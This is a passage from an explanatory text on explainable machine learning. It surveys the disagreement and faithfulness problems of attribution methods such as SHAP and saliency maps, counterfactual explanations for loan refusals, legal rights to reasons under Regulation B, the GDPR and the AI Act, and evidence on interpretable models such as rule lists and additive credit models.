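With a baseline of no wrong PINs, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards. The integral is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives a score of 1. With a baseline of one wrong PIN, the slope is 0 along the whole path, so the score is 0. It is legitimate to compare the customer with someone who made no mistakes or with someone who made one, but a clerk who sees only the score may not know which comparison it reflects.

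Software usually displays the scores for a picture as a heat map, with bright colours over the pixels that counted most. The usual baseline is an all-black image. The formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so any black pixel scores zero, and the heat map cannot highlight the black parts of a vehicle however much the network relied on them. Among other methods, SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM uses the last layer that still retains information about position, which produces a coarser map.

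### Methods that disagree

These methods often give different answers about the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

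The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They applied them to models of reoffending, credit risk, news topics and everyday objects in photographs. For a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite order for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed even more on the German credit data, which have twenty inputs. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

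For images, how closely two methods agreed depended on whether they scored patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which both scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. In the experiments on tabular data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs conflicted strongly with each other. The first pair measures the effect of a small change, while the second takes into account how far each input is from a reference point, often zero. Neither the 0 nor the 1 for the three wrong PINs is a mistake, but a clerk who mistook one kind of score for the other would misunderstand the decision.

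In a separate online study of data scientists, Krishna and colleagues asked how they handled conflicts between explanation methods. 86% of responses reflected either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no idea how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train the model. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

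### Heat maps of a scrambled network

A more direct test of faithfulness is to damage the network and check whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on heat maps for image networks, including Inception v3, a large network trained on everyday photographs. They replaced each network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until nothing it had learned remained. A heat map that depends on what the network learned should then no longer resemble the original.

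Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. In both cases, the maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative signs of its scores stopped matching the original almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers, but the map still visibly traced the outline of the bird in the photograph.

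In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so the network could only memorise the labels. It learned more than 95% of its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, several methods still produced maps that followed the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained model.

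To an image analyst, a heat map that outlines a truck looks convincing because the truck is in the image, but a network that had learned nothing about trucks might produce a similar map. Measuring the maps is often more reliable than judging them by eye, though it depends on the measure. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), which reviews these experiments, notes that some measures distinguished the intact network from the scrambled one when the maps looked alike.

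Passing the test proves fairly little, because a map could change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. Researchers still use it on new designs. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomising all the blocks of an image model changed its maps substantially. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), a study of the measures researchers use to grade heat maps.

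### What the scores cannot settle

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no formula can fix these failures within a large class of methods, those that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. It is linear if, when the inputs don't interact, each input's score depends only on its own part of the model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

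Even when a network has only one input, that input's score may not show how a small change in it would affect the prediction. Suppose a network predicts a risk of 0.50 at the baseline income of £20,000 and 0.30 at the applicant's income of £40,000. A complete method, whose scores add up to the change in prediction from the baseline, must give income a score of −0.20. In one such network, the predicted risk might fall steadily as income rises and continue to fall beyond £40,000. In another, it might fall to 0.25 at £35,000 and then climb. A small raise would lower the applicant's predicted risk in the first network and increase it in the second, but the score is −0.20 in both.

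The theorem generalises this. Suppose a validator uses only an input's score to decide whether the output rises or falls as that input increases near a given case. Her lowest success rate on networks where the output rises and her lowest on networks where it falls add up to at most 1. A coin toss also achieves 1, because it is right half the time on both kinds of network. The same limit applies to deciding whether the network uses a suspicious input, such as a watermark on an X-ray, at all.

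The theorem depends on two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small region the question is about, which is nearly always true. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way farther from it, which is true of neural networks of moderate size. The theorem does not apply to linear models, where most attribution methods identify the effects correctly, or to plain gradients, which reliably answer questions about small enough changes.

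The theorem concerns worst cases, so SHAP might still do better on the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets, including one on credit approval, and checked the scores against how the networks behaved when their inputs changed slightly. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was near chance on images. The experiments covered only small networks and two specific questions, but a lender asks one of those questions when reading a SHAP chart to find out what would happen if an applicant's income rose.

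The paper's alternative is to test the network directly. To learn whether an input matters near a particular case, a program can change that input repeatedly and record the outputs. By the paper's formula, if the output never changes by more than the input does, five random trials will detect a meaningful effect of one input about 92% of the time. For ten inputs changing together, it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to exceed 90%, and the number grows exponentially as inputs are added. An auditor who gives a lender's model invented applications is using a version of this approach. It works best when she knows exactly what she wants to find out.

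According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. A loan applicant's total debt and monthly repayments carry almost the same information, so one network may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking faithful to each network could change when the bank retrained its model. A ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of the networks, and one that left the two inputs tied would be incomplete. A computer has verified the proof, and the paper includes a template for telling users how unstable a ranking is.

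### Retrained networks and their explanations

In the Bank of England staff working paper *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) trained many networks on the same data with small changes in settings, then compared the networks' predictions and SHAP scores. The paper presents the researchers' views, not Bank policy.

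The first task was to predict which of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers would default, from 23 inputs such as age, sex, bills and recent repayments. The researchers trained 144 networks, one for each combination of four random seeds (numbers that fix the random start), two lengths of training, three learning rates, three network sizes and two training procedures. The second task was to predict the return of one share from the daily returns of 75 shares in the FTSE 100 index between 2001 and 2019. They tested two types of network designed for sequences, LSTM and GRU, on a calm period in 2005–06 and on the financial crisis of 2007–08.

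For each pair of networks, the researchers calculated the average difference in predictions and in SHAP scores, then converted both to a similarity scale from 0 for the least similar pair to 100 for the most similar. They used a regression to estimate how much each change of setting reduced the similarity. The starting levels in the table are the estimated similarities for pairs with the same settings.

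| Task | Explanations: starting level | Explanations: effect of a new seed | Predictions: starting level | Predictions: effect of a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card default | 52.8 | −3.9 | 73.9 | −8.3 |
| Shares, calm period, LSTM | 59.6 | −6.4 | 86.1 | −3.9 |
| Shares, calm period, GRU | 52.0 | −8.0 | 85.0 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Shares, crisis, LSTM | 52.9 | −6.4 | 88.9 | −2.5 (not significant) |
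| Shares, crisis, GRU | 55.3 | −7.4 | 88.8 | −1.1 (not significant) |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the networks make similar predictions for different reasons. The most recent repayment status was the most important input in 34% of the accurate card-default networks, but the paper also reports it as the least important in 34%. The customer's sex was the most important input in 9% of them according to one page of the paper and 12% according to another. In the share networks, a housebuilder's return was the most important input in 12% of cases and the least important in 31%. The explanations for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, were nearly the same whatever procedure the researchers used to fit it.

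The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for shares than for credit. The paper scales the two measures separately, each by its own most and least similar pair, so a 74 for predictions and a 53 for explanations are not directly comparable. On the share data, a new seed clearly changed the explanations and had little or no measurable effect on the predictions. On the credit data, the predictions moved further along their scale than the explanations moved along theirs. The credit networks had also learned very little, which makes it less surprising that they differ in the inputs they rely on. They classified about 78% to 80% of customers correctly, and a program that called everyone a good risk would have scored 77.88%.

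An explanation that changes when a network is retrained is not necessarily wrong. Two retrained networks may use different inputs, as Black and colleagues found with the German credit data, and a faithful method should then report different scores. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the variation could come from the networks, from SHAP's approximations or from both, and their design cannot separate the two. The distinction may not matter much to a customer who receives the explanation, because with another seed the bank could have reached the same decision and given her a different reason.

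The paper notes that a developer with many equally accurate networks may be tempted to pick the one whose explanation will please the bank's risk committee, perhaps one in which sex ranks low. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading. Kumar and colleagues recommend that firms train a wide range of competing networks before deployment and adopt only those whose predictions and explanations vary little enough to be acceptable. They also found that the share networks' predictions became more alike in the crisis, when the average network's predictions correlated strongly with those of 59% of the others, up from 24% in the calm period. Firms using such networks might therefore all sell at once, and supervisors would have no consistent explanation of the cause from the networks.

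### What developers gain from attributions

Defenders of attribution methods mostly have in mind a developer looking for faults before anyone relies on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back for testing. LIME revealed a shortcut that the accuracy figure did not. The program relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

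This kind of discovery does not require a perfectly faithful method. Once LIME flags a suspicious word, the developer can delete it from a hundred posts and see whether the model's answers change. If they don't, she has lost a few minutes. She could run the same kind of test on a fraud model that appears to rely on a customer's account number, or on a target-recognition network whose heat map highlights the corner of the image instead of the vehicle.

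Bilodeau and colleagues' results limit this defence, because detecting whether a model uses an irrelevant input was one of the two tasks on which SHAP did little better than chance. A method that performs this poorly will miss faults as well as raise false alarms. A validator can therefore treat a high score on a suspicious input as a lead, but should not treat a low score as proof that the model ignores that input. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation.

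Under 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, an insurer that wants to use a complex model might have to provide tools such as Shapley values or LIME. The insurer should also recognise the tools' limitations, and could consider a simpler model where the risk is high or the tools fall short.

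## Stating what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, usually the smallest, that would have changed the decision. It tells a rejected loan applicant what would have got her the loan, which attribution scores do not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that she would have received the loan with £45,000. Anyone who can run the model can check this claim by entering the new income. The method appeals to businesses partly because it does not require them to disclose or simplify their models.

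### Searching for the nearest approval

During training, a program keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the network's weights. To find a counterfactual, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs. If $x$ is the applicant's data, $f$ the network and $y'$ the score she needs, Wachter and colleagues look for altered inputs $x'$ that solve

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

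The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant. The program starts with random values for $x'$, calculates how the expression changes with each input, and repeatedly moves every input a small step in the direction that lowers the expression. If the score settles too far from the target, the program increases $\lambda$ and continues. The search can settle on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so the researchers run it from several starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

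Since inputs come in different units, the program also needs an exchange rate between, say, pounds and years of employment. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of people in the data from the median value of input $k$. A given change therefore counts for less if the input varies widely. This formula also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

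### Three true explanations for one refusal

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 49 on this formula:

$$\text{score}=2\times\text{income in thousands of pounds}-3\times\text{debt ratio in per cent}+100$$

The debt ratio is what the applicant owes as a percentage of her annual income. She earns £30,000 and has a debt ratio of 45%, so her score is 60 − 135 + 100 = 25, and she needs 24 more points. She could gain them by raising her income by £12,000, cutting her debt ratio by 8 percentage points, or doing half of each.

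Two lenders might use this formula but have different customers. Suppose the median absolute deviation of the debt ratio is 10 points at both lenders, while that of income is £10,000 at the first and £20,000 at the second.

| Change | New score | Distance, first lender | Distance, second lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by £12,000 | 49 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Debt ratio down by 8 points | 49 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
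| Income up by £6,000, debt ratio down by 4 points | 49 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The first lender would advise her to cut her debts and the second to earn more. If the first lender's program squared the scaled differences before adding them, that lender would advise her to earn about £3,700 more and lower her debt ratio by 5.5 points. All three explanations are true of the model, so faithfulness is no reason to prefer one.

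The choice matters a great deal to the applicant. At her present income, cutting the ratio by 8 points means repaying £2,400, which most people would find easier than raising their salary by 40%. Someone with no savings and a promotion coming might find the raise easier. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that distance should be measured by the money, effort or time a change would require of this particular person. The training data do not contain that information. A lender could collect it by asking about her health, family and plans, but respecting her autonomy in this way would invade her privacy.

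A lender that explains how an applicant could have qualified for a loan must also choose the interest rate of that loan. Barocas and colleagues point out that it could pick the most profitable rate. An applicant who learns only how to qualify for an expensive loan may never find out that a cheaper one was possible.

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals to choose from. This also corrects a likely misreading, since an applicant told only that a debt ratio of 37% would have been enough may think it was her only way to get the loan. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing counterfactual programs produce a kind of sufficient reason.

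The more counterfactuals a lender gives, however, the more it reveals about its model. In the loan example, two are enough to reveal the whole approval rule. If £12,000 of income has the same effect as 8 points of debt ratio, each point is worth £1,500, and the applicant can work out every combination that would pass. A network's approval rule is rarely so simple and would take many more counterfactuals to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues expect that enough of them, or an interactive tool, would eventually expose the model. A lender that wants to keep its model secret therefore has a reason to offer few.

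### Implausible and impossible changes

Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. When they measured the size of a change by plain squared distance, the program changed race, which the data code as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 or 1, it produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling each input by how much it varies removed the absurd grades, and the final explanations were readable. For example, one student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0.

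For both black students in the example, the final explanation also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. The same network's explanations for white students never changed race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged therefore doesn't show that the prediction was independent of race. Barocas and colleagues add that searching for the easiest changes may hide the influence of characteristics that nobody can change, and so mislead people into thinking they could control the outcome.

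A developer can forbid changes to race or age and keep every value within the range seen in training, but the combination of values may still be unrealistic. In the loan example, the first explanation raises the applicant's income to £42,000 and leaves her debt ratio at 45%, which implies debts of £18,900 when she owes only £13,500. If her debts stay the same, the ratio falls as her income rises, and an income of about £34,100 is enough. The explanation is true of the model but overstates the raise she needs almost threefold.

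Links between inputs can also make advice too optimistic. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who is told to earn more and moves to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero. If the model also uses length of employment, the lender may refuse her again, and she could not have learned from the explanation that staying in her job mattered. Sometimes the advice is merely pointless, as when a raise would take six months of gruelling work but the applicant would have qualified anyway after six more months in the same job.

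Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats inputs as independent, but respond that reliable causal models are hard to build and that a counterfactual can help people check their data without one. If the applicant reads that a debt ratio of 37% would have been enough, but her bank statements show that hers was 35%, she has found an error and can contest the refusal without changing her finances. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to challenge a past decision, but a weaker defence of using them as advice.

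In images, the smallest change that makes a network relabel a rocket launcher as a truck is often scattered across many pixels and too faint for an analyst to see. Such a change shows that the network is fragile, but not which features of the vehicle led the network to label it a launcher.

### Advice that expires

Researchers say a person has recourse when she can reverse a decision by changing her circumstances. Changing them takes time, and the model may change in the meantime. Suppose the applicant repays £2,400 and returns six months later with a debt ratio of 37%. The lender has since retrained its model after a rise in defaults, which raised the weight on the debt ratio from 3 to 3.5. Her score is 60 − 129.5 + 100 = 30.5, and the lender refuses her again although she did what it advised.

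Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, for example because of a recession or because earlier explanations have changed how borrowers behave. The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to retraining, since it lies at the threshold, where a slight change to the model can reverse the decision. Even retraining on the same data from a different random start could reverse it, since Black and colleagues found that equally accurate credit networks often disagree. The lender could recommend a larger change as a safety margin, but the applicant would then have to do more than the current model requires.

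An applicant may also miss the recommended target. A network could learn to favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who waits too long loses the benefit. Developers can prevent this with monotonicity constraints, which ensure that moving an input in the recommended direction never hurts the applicant.

Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended changes, the lender should give her the loan even if its model has changed. This moves the risk of retraining from the applicant to the lender, which decides when to retrain. The lender might then have to lend to people its new model considers bad risks, so it would probably want the promise to expire after a fixed period and to lapse if her other circumstances got worse.

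### American rules on reasons for refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. The lender must give all the principal reasons, such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Lenders usually give no more than four, although Regulation B sets no hard limit. According to the official interpretation, they need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can cite "length of residence", for example, without saying whether the applicant's was too long or too short.

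The interpretation suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In the loan example, suppose those who only just passed have an average income of £38,000 and an average debt ratio of 42%, while the averages for all applicants are £34,000 and 33%.

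| Comparison group | Points below average on income | Points below average on debt ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 16 | 9 | Income |
| All applicants | 8 | 36 | Debt ratio |

The notice would list both factors if there were two, but with a hundred, the choice of comparison group could determine which four the applicant sees. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use either method. Both methods also depend on each factor having its own points, as on a traditional scorecard. A neural network has no such points, so a lender would have to estimate them with a method such as SHAP, whose results can change when the network is retrained. That makes it hard to show that the listed reasons are the actual ones.

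A 2022 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when they use complex algorithms. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the official sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal reason for the refusal. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025.

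The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The regulation's official commentary, quoted by CDIA, a trade association for credit-reporting companies, requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. A lender that uses an opaque network still has the same legal duty, but no longer has the bureau's published view of how that duty applies to it.

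An accurate list of principal reasons satisfies Regulation B. A counterfactual alone might not, because it states what would have been enough to change the decision and can omit a factor that weighed heavily against the applicant. In the loan example, the first lender's counterfactual includes only the debt ratio, although income is the main reason when the applicant is compared with people who narrowly passed. A general description of the procedure, such as "our model compares you with past borrowers", does not satisfy the rule because it gives no reason specific to her.

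### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such a decision because of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 separately entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that these articles created no binding right to an explanation, since the word appears only in the non-binding recital 71. Two later rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have largely superseded that view.

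The first, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), concerned a German credit agency that calculated scores but left the lending decision to banks. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency could have said it made no decision, and the bank could have said a person made it. Article 22 therefore applies even when a person approves the decision, if the score largely determines the outcome.

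The second, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), arose after a mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

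Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also creates a right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the deployer (the organisation that uses a high-risk system) must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision need not be fully automated. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, says systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The Act exempts fraud detection, so Article 86 does not help a customer whose bank blocked a card payment as suspicious.

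Rejected applicants will probably struggle to use Article 86 before December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies. The amendments adopted by the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk, but did not postpone Article 86. The right has therefore formally applied since August, but the classification it depends on does not yet apply. Even after December 2027, the Act will cover private lenders' systems already in service only if their design changes significantly, and it is uncertain whether routine retraining would count.

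No court appears to have ruled on what an Article 86 explanation must contain, so the last row of this table is the most tentative.

| Rule | List of principal reasons | Counterfactual | Account of procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Yes, if specific and accurate | Not reliably, since it can omit a principal reason | No |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Probably not alone, since it need not explain how the data were used | Possibly, if it covers the data that mattered | Yes, if intelligible and specific to the person's data |
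| AI Act, Article 86 | Covers the main elements, but not the system's role | Covers some of the main elements at most | Covers the system's role, but not the main elements |

A lender that wanted to comply with all three could tell the applicant what the score was for, how much it influenced the decision, which factors counted most against her, and which one or two realistic changes would have led to approval. This would fit on a page, but its accuracy would depend on the lender's ability to identify those factors correctly.

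### People struck by a weapon

A person whom a targeting system marks as a target has no comparable right. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Even without that exclusion, an EU law on products and their users would do little for someone in a war outside the EU. The law of targeting imposes duties on the attacker but does not give the person under attack a right to a hearing.

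Militaries have practical reasons not to tell people why a system marked them as targets. An applicant starts the process herself, but a fighter who learned he was a target could escape, and a counterfactual would show him how to avoid being marked. However, secrecy also prevents a civilian marked by mistake from pointing out the error. Suppose a system scored a man highly because he used a phone that once belonged to a fighter. He could quickly explain this if asked, but an inquiry or compensation after a strike would come too late for him.

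Before a strike, an analyst on the attacking side could ask, on the targeted man's behalf, which single piece of information, if wrong, would take him off the list, and then check it against another source. Staff who plan air sorties 72 hours ahead have time to do this, but an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds does not.

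## Models simple enough to read directly

If a lender scores applicants with a short points card, its staff can read the reasons for a refusal directly off the card, without using SHAP. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models like this instead of opaque ones with explanations attached. Her claim that this usually sacrifices little or no accuracy holds up fairly well for tables of data, but is much weaker for images and text.

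### Rudin's argument

Rudin points out that if a post-hoc explanation matched the network in every respect, the bank could discard the network and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the network in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the person reading it cannot tell which group her case is in. Even when the outputs closely agree, the explanation may misdescribe how the network produces them. For example, a formula that uses race can closely imitate a program that uses only age and criminal record, because the three are correlated. A judge who read that formula would wrongly conclude that the program uses race.

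Rudin calls the trade-off many researchers accept between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least where the data form a table whose columns already mean something, such as income or late payments. She argues that the more models fit the data about equally well, the more likely one of them is to be simple. The same multiplicity makes explanations of networks unstable. Rudin presents her argument as a theory about why simple, accurate models turn up so often, so it still needs testing on each problem.

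She adds that reading a model can help improve it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Models with fewer inputs also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. Rudin reports that a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

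She suggests forbidding organisations from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require them to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

Vendors may resist readable models because they can hardly charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin accepts this, and also that good readable models take expert time to build. To the worry that people will game such models, she answers that a well-designed credit score should reward only changes that make someone a better borrower. This answer is weaker for fraud, since a thief can keep each payment below a published threshold and continue stealing. But a bank can keep a model secret from the public and still let its own staff and supervisors read it, and *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) argues for such models.

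### How readable models work

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The Florida list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

$$\text{share of past cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

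If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS uses mathematical proofs to skip most of the enormous number of possible lists, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

A scorecard adds up points. Rudin describes one that predicts reoffending. A prisoner gets a point for each of four facts, such as being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. A program chose which facts to count and how many points to give each, although the card looks like something a person wrote.

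Generalised additive models are more flexible because they replace the fixed points with a curve for each input:

$$\text{score}=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Each function $f$ may bend or jump, but it depends on only one input, so a loan officer can look at it separately. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a credit model from such functions in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. One of its inputs is an external risk estimate, a number that summarizes several signs of credit risk and is higher for safer borrowers.

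| External risk estimate | Points added to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | +1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

When an applicant's estimate rises from 63 to 64, she loses 0.782 risk points, whatever else is in her file. Chen and colleagues sort the 23 inputs into ten named groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. The model predicts a risk from each group, then combines the ten predictions in a weighted sum. It is structured as a small neural network with one named hidden unit for each group.

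The curve in the table never rises as the estimate increases, because the training procedure forbids negative additions. The program starts everyone at −1.094, then adds 0.768 if the estimate is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, and so on. Engineers can constrain an ordinary network in a similar way by forbidding negative weights on every path from an input to the output. If the units' functions never decrease, a rise in that input can then never lower the score, though the network remains opaque in other respects.

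These restrictions rule out some useful patterns. No sum $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$ can reproduce the card company's alarm, which sounds when exactly one of its two signals is present. In any such sum, the outputs for "neither" and "both" must have the same total as the outputs for the two single cases, but the alarm's totals are 0 and 2. A network in which foreign payments can only raise the score fails too. An additive model can reproduce the alarm with one extra term for the pair of inputs, which a clerk could read as a table of four cells. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model, selects such pairs automatically. A pattern that involves five inputs at once would be much harder to display.

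### Measured differences in accuracy

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that unintentionally tested Rudin's claim. FICO released about 10,000 real applications for credit secured on a home and asked entrants to build an opaque model to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments, then explain the model. Two prizes went to teams that built readable models instead.

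IBM's team took first place with two rules of three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rules were 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The judges showed data scientists the explanations and asked them to predict the model's output. The data scientists' accuracy counted for 70% of the mark and their speed for 30%.

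Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, won another award for their additive model and later compared it with many alternatives. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good payer, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Stepped" inputs are those the researchers had already divided into ranges, as in the risk-estimate table.

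| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression, stepped inputs | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost, stepped inputs | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best neural network, stepped inputs | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original inputs | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Best neural network, original inputs | 69.9% | 0.764 |
| IBM's rule method | 71.1% | 0.621 |

XGBoost combines many small decision trees and is often among the most accurate methods for tabular data. The top four results are too close to separate statistically. Preparing the inputs well mattered more than the choice between these models, which supports Rudin's view that people improve a model by working on the data. The two rules scored well on accuracy but poorly on AUC because they only sort applicants into two groups. A lender that wants to set interest rates by risk or change its threshold needs a finer ranking.

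FICO's data favoured readable models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the original contest paper, notes that each of the 23 inputs already had a clear meaning and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. The gaps between algorithms have been larger on other credit data. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles consistently raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. This paper's compromise is to keep a readable model and add a more complex correction, which then needs explaining.

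Researchers studying fraud often use a public set of 284,807 European card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli, 2026) reports that its additive model caught 75.5% of frauds and XGBoost caught 73.6%. These percentages fit a test set with 110 frauds, in which case the models caught 83 and 81, a difference too small to show that either is better. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.981 for both methods on the same data and 0.979 for plain logistic regression. Neither comparison includes a neural network. On another large fraud dataset, *Interpretable vs Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection* (2026) found that the way engineers turn categories into numbers changes the AUC by about 0.01, which is more than the gap between the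 three models in the 2025 paper.

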